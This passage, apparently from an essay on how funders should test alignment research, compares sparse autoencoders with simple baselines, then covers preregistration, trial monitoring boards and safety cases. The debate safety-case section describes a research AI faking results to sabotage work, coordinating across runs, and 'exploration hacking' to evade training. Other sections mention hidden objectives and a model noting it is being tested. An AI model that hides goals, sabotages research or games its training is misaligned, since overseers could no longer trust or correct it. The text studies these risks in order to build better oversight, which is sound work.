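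Difference in means subtracts the average activations for passages without the concept from the average for passages with it. This very simple method beat SAEs at both tasks. Using the training passages to choose a feature didn't improve SAEs' steering, but it made them much better at detection, though only about as good as a program that counts words without using the network's activations.

Wu and colleagues had their own method to promote, and it did well, but that doesn't explain why SAEs lost to prompting and difference in means, which other people had invented. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which were often shallow. Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the low scores, although using the SAEs' own labels seems to favor SAEs. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, also advised them on choosing features.

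The other study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested SAEs on probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. It compared probes trained on SAE features with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the raw activations. The tests included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training ones. Averaged across datasets, logistic regression did better under every condition. Smith and colleagues say exceptions were rare and occurred when the labels were very unreliable and possibly when there was little data.

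SAEs also seemed useful for finding bad data. One feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as a dataset's official labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could get similar results. The team had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the SAEs' apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong alternative.

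The probing study was only partly an outside test, because two of its five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also belonged to the DeepMind team.

### DeepMind tests its own tool

Smith and colleagues published their own test in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to do something ambitious, such as exposing a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some useful task easier. They wanted a task that was objectively measurable, mattered to other people and might suit SAEs, so they chose detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's safety training).

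The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected an ordinary probe to do better on familiar prompts, but thought a probe limited to a few SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

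The opposite happened. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE was losing some of the relevant information.

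SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed because one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups seemed to detect question marks. They fixed the data before the final comparison. This helped the ordinary probe win, since it might otherwise have learned to look for question marks too.

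The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It did not think its own experiment was enough to justify this, and also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and making models forget information. Several negative results are stronger evidence than one, but these were not fully independent. The DeepMind and AxBench experiments both used Gemma Scope, and the probing study shared two authors with the DeepMind study.

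Smith and colleagues wondered whether even a perfect SAE would have beaten the simpler method. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs might have missed the concepts that mattered. These explanations are reasonable, but the team proposed them after seeing the result. Beforehand, they had said that SAEs should beat the simpler method or at least come close, but they hadn't set a number or decided what would follow from a failure.

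DeepMind's team both built and judged its sparse autoencoders, and it held all five powers over the criterion, which would have been a good reason to distrust a pass. A failure is more convincing, just as a funder can trust a verdict that goes against the test's designer. It was also easier for the team to be candid because it had other projects to move to and a useful finding to report about ordinary probes. By December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems.

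### Choosing better features, or a different job

Some researchers replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it, and finds that few do both. This would explain why choosing better detectors did not improve steering in AxBench. When features were selected by their effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among the methods that work on activations at one layer of the larger Gemma model, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another.

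Jørgensen and Hansen went further by replacing the automatic labels. They looked for features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on steering. These features scored close to LoRA on AxBench's measure, though still below prompting. Some of the gain may have come from testing only concepts that had a good feature.

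Both replies show that AxBench underestimated what SAEs can do. But the second weakens the method's main attraction, which was finding concepts without labelled examples. Someone who already has labelled posts about baseball can train a probe on them instead.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is a slightly unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. This objection is irrelevant to a funder who wants a model to write about baseball, but it matters more if the aim is to control a model that might ignore its instructions, which AxBench did not test.

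A more important defence is that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. An auditor must guess what a hidden objective is before training a probe for it, whereas an SAE might reveal the objective. Smith and colleagues accepted this argument and were especially hopeful about investigations like Anthropic's auditing game. Their own discovery about question marks is a small example. But SAEs should also be compared with other methods of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset problems without using SAEs.

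The best recent evidence from audits comes from a tool other than SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this helped reveal cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI auditors with the tool also beat the alternatives at investigating a model that had been made misaligned on purpose. These results support the idea that tools which need no labels can find surprises, but they aren't evidence that SAEs are the right tools.

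### Whether there was anything to untangle

All these tests rested on the assumption that individual neurons were too confusing to use. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition, and now thinks researchers misread it. He works at Goodfire, a company that once offered a tool for steering Llama 3 with SAEs.

Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1 on poor tools and on problems with the network's design. When he retrained it with ordinary design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related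 things. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job. That is a serious weakness in a criterion, because someone who wants neurons to appear to have only one job can define jobs more broadly.

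Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for setting a failure criterion. It lists three findings that would have counted against neurons: that they rarely have identifiable roles, that no short description covers what activates them, and that descriptions can't predict when they fire. In the model studied, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant activations raised prediction error by only 2.9%. A judge using the neuron descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and passages on closely related subjects would make the test harder.

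Outsiders soon checked the first result. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing under the name inneratom-ai tested 23 models using the same 2.9% limit. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The builders had reported the share, which makes networks look simpler than the number the outsiders emphasised. Both figures are correct, but neither measures whether a person could understand the neurons.

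In November, Anthropic published a more limited defence of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and to another about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

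Cammarata challenges the premise behind SAEs, that superposition makes a network unreadable until a second model untangles it. He is more optimistic than before about the wider premise of interpretability, that people can understand a network from its parts. Shone and Dunlap weaken the case for needing SAEs but do not rule out superposition. Each neuron adds its own direction to a running total that later layers take as input, and a large model can have over a million neurons but only a few thousand numbers in that total. The directions must therefore overlap, even if every neuron has one clear function. The SAEs in AxBench and DeepMind's experiment worked on this total, so they may still have had overlapping directions to separate.

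*Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts, one of the AxBench researchers, considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Goodfire has money at stake, since it has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

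The field has at least begun to compare new tools with simple ones much sooner. Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* on the same day as Part 1. They report that neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

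### Who set the test, and what was in it

For SAEs, testing against a simple method seems to have mattered more than who ran the test. Stanford's researchers had a rival method, the probing team wanted SAEs to win, and DeepMind had built the SAEs it was testing, yet all three found that simpler methods did better. SAEs had looked much better on their builders' earlier measures because an SAE could do well on those without being useful for anything.

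A practical task helped because it gave people something to compare, but it could still have misled them without a baseline. A detector's score of 0.917 is less impressive when counting words scores 0.914.

The people setting the test still made choices that affected the results. AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels, which hurt SAEs, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched their labels, which helped SAEs. Kantamneni's team could have stopped at the first weak baseline and published a success. A funder could reduce this problem by letting the builders choose a task that suits their method and asking a critic to choose the simplest method that might do the task equally well.

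Who set the test also affected what happened next. AxBench prompted other researchers to find better ways of choosing features, while DeepMind's team was able to change its own plans and did. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction without citing a failed test. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts less emphasis on fully decomposing networks and more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down.

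## Fixing the criterion in advance and giving the ruling to someone else

DeepMind's team never said beforehand how badly its sparse autoencoders would have to perform to count as a failure, so it was free to decide after seeing the results. Researchers who want to give up this freedom can preregister a study, which means publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see any data.

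Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose which results to report based on how they turned out. If researchers record ten measures of a useless drug's effects, the drug may well seem to help on one of them by chance, just as a flawed agenda may pass one of several runs. Researchers who named their main measure beforehand can't switch to the favorable one without leaving evidence. They also can't easily pass off a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as the one they set out to test.

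A researcher can still choose not to publish a disappointing preregistered study, and a journal can still reject it. Registered reports are meant to prevent this. As Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, authors send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the research. Reviewers can ask for changes. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Reviewers later check that the authors did so, but may not dispute the methods again. Psychology journals began offering the format in 2013, although a parapsychology journal had used a version of it from 1976 to 1992.

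### Fewer favourable results

If registered reports reduce bias, they should support their authors' hypotheses less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Among the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

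The share of positive results fell similarly in medicine when researchers began registering trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published later were all registered in advance, and only two found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have reported a success if their researchers could have picked the outcome afterward.

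But nobody assigned these studies to a format at random. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know the journal will publish any result, and that registered reports may attract unusually careful authors. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and much besides registration changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They still say their study can't show that registration caused the drop.

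Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish seems to make much less difference. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, though the preregistered studies had larger samples (median 216 versus 116). In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found full support for the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%).

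These studies aren't directly comparable with Scheel's. Van den Akker and colleagues counted results for every hypothesis they could find, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper and treated partial support as a positive result. Also, no one chose at random which studies to preregister. Still, a dated plan alone seems unlikely to produce a difference anywhere near as large as the one between 96% and 44%.

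### Plans that nobody enforces

Preregistration may have little effect partly because researchers don't stick to their plans. In late 2015, a team at Oxford began checking every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the outcomes reported with those planned (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. In total, the trials reported 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. The team did not object to changes that a trial's paper declared, since there can be good reasons to change an outcome.

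The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the trials had broken. The plans were on record, but the people who could have enforced them often chose not to. Checking was also slow, taking one to seven hours per trial.

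A much larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), pooled results covering 6,314 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Many of the underlying articles did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the share with undisclosed changes may be smaller. The review also mentions an attempt to fix the problem by sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this had no detectable effect.

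Psychologists have done no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared 27 preregistered studies with their plans. Two followed the plan exactly, one disclosed all its changes, and 24 contained at least one change that the authors had not fully disclosed. Claesen and colleagues were strict, and counted even small discrepancies. But they also had to set aside another 11 plans that were too vague to check or too hard to identify. In the sports science study, 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had either not registered one or had registered a different one. (Bennett and colleagues set a better example themselves. They had predicted in their own preregistration that 15% to 25% of papers would be preregistered, reported that only 10% were, and listed the changes they had made to their plan.)

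A funder that asks for preregistration should also pay someone to compare the final report with the plan. It could hold back the last payment until that person has finished.

### Test data that researchers use twice

Machine learning researchers already have their own safeguard. They set aside some examples as test data, train a model on the rest, and then test it on the examples they set aside. The score is only trustworthy the first time, because a researcher who adjusts the model after a bad score and tests it again is partly fitting it to the test.

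*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a form that researchers fill in twice. Before training any models, they write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines for comparison. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its details, any changes to their earlier answers, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

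Six PhD students tried the form on a task that involved predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Afterwards, each was asked what they would do if a model scored lower on the test data than expected. Three described ways of changing the model or the data and testing again, although the form was designed to prevent this. Retesting would make the final score misleading unless they reported every attempt. Six students are far too few to show how common the habit is, and there was no comparison group, but the answers suggest that researchers need to understand the rule as well as sign it.

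A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried something closer to registered reports, with reviewers judging proposals before the authors ran their experiments. In alignment research, the organisers of Anthropic's 2025 auditing game wrote down the hidden objective before the search for it began. Goodfire's 2026 paper on neurons also listed findings that would have counted against its claims. However, readers can't tell from a list published with the results whether it was written before them, so a team needs a dated public record to show that it was.

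### Preregistering an easy test

Preregistration determines when someone sets a criterion, but not who sets it or how hard it is to meet. Hofman and colleagues give an example from research on predicting reposts on social media. If researchers ask whether a message will get at least ten reposts, a model can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages get that many. If they ask how many reposts it will get, the predictions explain only about 35% of the variation. A proposer could preregister the easier question, follow the plan, and report success.

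The same thing could easily happen with an alignment agenda. Suppose a proposer preregisters the prediction that auditors will find more planted objectives with a new interpretability tool than without it. Even if the proposer hides nothing, a useless tool would pass this test nearly half the time by luck.

Preregistration helps with hidden runs, because a proposer who registers a single run can't quietly do five and report only the best. But a flawed agenda is just as likely to pass that one run unless someone makes the test harder. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* uses Mayo's idea of severity to argue that a preregistered claim is worth more if it is specific and easy to falsify.

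Registered reports go further because outside reviewers see the test before anyone runs it and can reject an easy one. But the reviewers have no say in what happens to the theory afterwards, so somebody also has to rule on the result. The Cogitate consortium published predictions that both sides had endorsed, yet its project ended without a verdict.

### A committee that watches the results

Medical researchers often give this job to a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who examine the results while a trial is running. For example, the protocol for *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, a trial of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, requires at least three senior experts on the committee with no ties to the sponsor or the trial.

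According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the committee's stopping thresholds must be in place before it first looks at the data, because every extra look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference. If the committee looks four times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as it sees such a difference, the chance rises to about 13%.

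The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the start. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and will continue until 400 people have died, with a look after every 100 deaths. At each look, the committee calculates a number called z, which measures how surprising the difference would be if the drug did nothing:

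z = (difference in deaths between the groups) / √(total deaths)

It recommends stopping at look number k if z is at least 2.02 × √(4/k), whichever group has more deaths. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug has no effect.

| Total deaths | z needed to stop | p-value | Smallest difference that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.05 | 0.00005 | 71 deaths to 29 |
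| 200 | 2.86 | 0.004 | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 0.043 | 221 to 179 |

In this example, the threshold at every look is a gap of 42 deaths between the two groups. A gap that size is extraordinary among the first 100 deaths but fairly modest among 400. The committee also loses very little by looking early, because the final significance threshold is only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05.

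Committees treat these boundaries as guidance. In a trial of the beta-blocker propranolol, the committee recommended stopping nine months early because the drug was clearly working. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy report in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that it considered several statistical methods and also what the consent form had told participants. The committee does not always make the final decision. In the trial described in *Data Monitoring Experience in the Metoprolol CR/XL Randomized*, a separate steering committee stopped the trial on the monitors' recommendation, at half the planned number of deaths. The monitors judged the results and the steering committee decided whether to stop, but neither group could choose a new standard after seeing the results without everyone noticing.

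### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at suppressing these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also save lives. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats did save lives. It first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with it or take a placebo. Judged by the number of extra heartbeats, the treatment had already worked for every patient who was randomized.

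The trial's safety board reviewed the results in April 1989. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among the 730 patients taking either drug and 22 among the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs, although the trial had recorded only 15% of the events they had planned for, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the study, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, reports that its trial also ended early, after too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

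An alignment method that improves a benchmark score could go wrong in the same way as these heart drugs did. Extra heartbeats predicted death well, and the drugs reliably reduced them, but deaths went up. Doctors treating individual patients could hardly have noticed, since people who have had heart attacks often die anyway. Detecting the harm required a comparison group, a count of deaths instead of heartbeats, and a board that could read the results before the trial was over.

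The board's independence probably mattered too. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial written soon afterwards, Maloney (1989) stresses that the monitors were completely separate from both the investigators and the manufacturers, and says the result surprised them. The manufacturers had been marketing the drugs vigorously, and a company in that position might well have asked for a few more months of data.

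A cautious stopping rule that was equally strict about harm and benefit might have let the trial continue for those months. With only 15% of the planned events, the O'Brien-Fleming formula above would require a z of about 5, and a simple calculation from the trial's deaths gives a z of just under 4. Committees can avoid this delay by setting a lower threshold for harm. A funder could likewise stop an alignment project on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the project a success, especially if a developer already relies on the method.

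Doctors were angry because many of them learned of the deaths from newspapers and television, at the same time as their frightened patients. According to Maloney, the government argued that telling doctors first would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths. An alignment funder should also decide beforehand who will hear about a failed test and how soon.

The analogy with medicine is limited because deaths are easy to count and medicine has many experts with no stake in a particular drug. Alignment is a small field, and even the advisers on Open Philanthropy's panel were not entirely neutral, so a funder may have to recruit some of its committee from statistics or computer security.

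### An entry for an alignment agenda

This invented entry is for the interpretability tool in the earlier example. The funder, the proposer and a critic sign it before the proposer has access to any of the test models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our tool helps auditors find hidden behaviours that people have planted in language models. |
| Measure | The share of 200 test models in which an AI auditor correctly names the planted behaviour, with one attempt per model. The auditor also examines 50 ordinary models, to count false alarms. |
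| Baseline | The same auditor, with the same time and computing power, using the best simple method that the critic can suggest. |
| Threshold | The tool passes if it raises the share by at least 10 percentage points and causes no more than five false alarms. Any other result is a fail. |
| Date | The parties register this entry on 1 March 2027, and the test begins on 1 September. |
| Who rules | Three people whom the funder appoints and both sides accept. They plant the behaviours, run the test once, and publish the result and their ruling by 1 October. |
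| What follows | If the tool fails, the grant ends on 31 December 2027, and the proposer withdraws the claim from any safety case that uses it. |

The 10-point threshold is the main protection against a useless tool passing by luck. If the auditor finds 40% of the planted behaviours with the simple method, and each audit is independent, a tool that adds nothing would pass only about 2% of the time. It would pass nearly half the time if any improvement counted. A tool that really raises the share to 55% would pass about 85% of the time.

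The proposer may need to change the entry after March, perhaps because a new model has made the auditor obsolete. The three judges can approve changes until the test begins, and they publish each change next to the original entry with the reason. Once the test begins, the proposer can still argue that it was unfair, but the judges rule on the entry as it stands.

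## Writing stopping conditions into a safety case

In the invented entry, a proposer whose interpretability tool fails has to withdraw the claim about the tool from any safety case that uses it. The developer who wrote the safety case then needs to know which other claims depended on that one and whether the model can stay in use without them.

### Claims, defeaters and indicators

A safety case is easier to revise if its author has broken it into parts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation with four main kinds of parts. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, supports a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. A defeater is a possible fact that, if true, would make the evidence invalid or insufficient.

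Koopman (2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. The main claim is that a car avoids pedestrians, and the argument for it rests on three smaller claims: that the car detects pedestrians, that it steers around them, and that it stops if it can't. Each needs its own evidence. One defeater would be that the car fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, which would make the main claim false even if the steering tests were still good.

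The interpretability tool could be used in a safety case in a similar way. Auditors search a new model for a dangerous hidden objective with the tool and find nothing, so the developer claims that the model has none. This argument assumes that the auditors would probably have found such an objective if there were one, and the test on 200 models is evidence for that assumption.

That evidence may be much too weak, even if the tool passed its test. Suppose the test required the tool to raise the share of planted behaviours that auditors found by at least 10 percentage points, and the share rose from 40% to 55%. Auditors would still miss 45% of them. If there was a 10% chance that the new model was hiding something, a clean audit would lower it to about 4.8% with the tool, compared with 6.3% without it (ignoring false alarms). That improvement could justify another year of funding, but it would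 hardly support a claim that the model is safe. A safety case needs its own threshold, based on how much risk is acceptable.

The developer also has to keep checking the claim after release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measure with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The smoothness of a car's ride or a score on an alignment benchmark is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

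A claim can be false even when its indicators look fine, because an indicator detects only some of the ways in which the claim could fail. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to supplement lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, with leading indicators, which give some warning. For the interpretability tool, a lagging indicator would be the number of released models that turned out to have a hidden objective after a clean audit. For a leading indicator, the developer could plant new behaviours in a copy of the latest model every month and measure the share that auditors find. If they found fewer than half, the developer could no longer claim that auditors would probably find a real one.

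Crossing a threshold can trigger a response short of a full shutdown. For self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering the speed to keeping the cars out of certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. A developer could similarly cut off a language model's internet access before withdrawing the model altogether. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check whether the other indicators are adequate. If an accident happens when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, the developer was monitoring the wrong things. Ratiu and colleagues present this as initial work, and one of their doubts is that the response could come too late to prevent losses.

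### A safety case for debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results, so the developers train it through debate, using a version of the prover-estimator rules, and keep training it while it does the research.

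The safety case depends on four claims. The last column of the table restates some of the sketch's defeaters as findings someone could report.

| Claim | Main support | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play about as well as they can. | More training brings little extra reward, and the model isn't avoiding better strategies. | With more training, one debater does much better against an unchanged opponent. |
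| When both play that well, the answers are nearly always correct. | A proof about the debate rules, and trials with human judges. | False answers regularly win, because of obfuscated arguments or a bias that judges share. |
| The error rate stays low while the system is in use. | Training continues on the system's new answers and actions. | The error rate rises above its limit between rounds of training. |
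| The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors. | The datacentre is offline, the developers reset it, and several debates check each paper. | A sabotaged paper needs fewer bad actions than the developers assumed, or separate runs can coordinate. |

The claim about training is the hardest to support. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training could not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The model's rewards would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. One check Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the first improves a lot, the two had not reached their best play. But they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap.

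The claim about harm is easier to quantify. Suppose, for illustration, that the system takes 1,000 actions per paper, that sabotage requires at least five bad ones, and that errors are independent.

| Error rate | Chance of five or more errors in one paper | Chance that this happens at least once in 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 56% | Almost certain |

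A developer who considered only one paper might choose a threshold of 0.1%, but would find it much too generous after a hundred. These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption, which Buhl and colleagues also make, that every error is part of a plot. They could still be too optimistic, because an agent intent on sabotage might save its errors for a single paper, and a low average would then offer little protection.

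Even measuring such a low error rate is difficult. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions without finding a mistake. They can only do this where they can tell what the right action was, and debate is meant to supervise a system where they often can't.

Some findings should end the research funding but not the use of the system, and others should do the reverse. If most useful questions have no stable argument, the prover-estimator rules will give no answer to them. The system would be nearly useless but still safe, so a funder should probably stop paying for the research, while the developer would not have to withdraw a safety claim. If the datacentre's reset doesn't work, the developer has to stop using the system, but nobody has learned anything about debate. A stopping condition should therefore specify whether it ends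 the grant, the deployment or both.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They left the evidence for some claims blank, including the claim about stability. They noted that debate had improved judges' accuracy in experiments where the debaters knew things the judges didn't, but not when the judges had similar information to the debaters. The sketch doesn't cover systems that could do serious harm with a handful of actions, since developers couldn't retrain such a system in time to correct it. The sketch is still useful to a funder because the blanks are obvious places to put a failure criterion.

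### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Older industries have learned that people can write a long safety case without finding out whether the system is safe. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire in flight over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) says that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, in an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

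Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An aircraft with a fire risk that rarely leads to a fire could easily have the same record.

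Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes beyond one aircraft. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her criticisms, since people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it. There are also alternatives to a safety case. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) notes that regulators differ greatly in how they decide that a system is acceptable and in what evidence they require.

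Defenders of safety cases accept some of this. Wilkinson, reviewing one of Leveson's papers, thought it gave useful reminders of the method's limits but didn't show that the method fails, and that it gave Nimrod too much attention compared with research that had found benefits. Wilkinson also conceded that there is little rigorous evidence either way, since major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. Haddon-Cave blamed the way the Nimrod safety case was carried out. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

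Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but dismiss some other objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. This reply may not help AI developers much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety cases in other industries are meant to guide decisions throughout the system's life.

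Listing defeaters early should reduce the bias, but not if the people making the list already think the system is safe, because they will tend to list the dangers they have dealt with. Buhl and colleagues include a claim that they have missed no important problem with debate's ability to find the truth. A developer would support this claim by showing that enough people had tried to find such a problem, but the sketch doesn't set a number for "enough". A critic could choose that number and add defeaters that the developer would rather leave out.

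### Limits that developers set for themselves

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever creates the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means. Even a standard as detailed as UL 4600 leaves that decision, the most important one, to the developer. AI developers have a similar freedom. Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed in its own policies to safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI in theirs to similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

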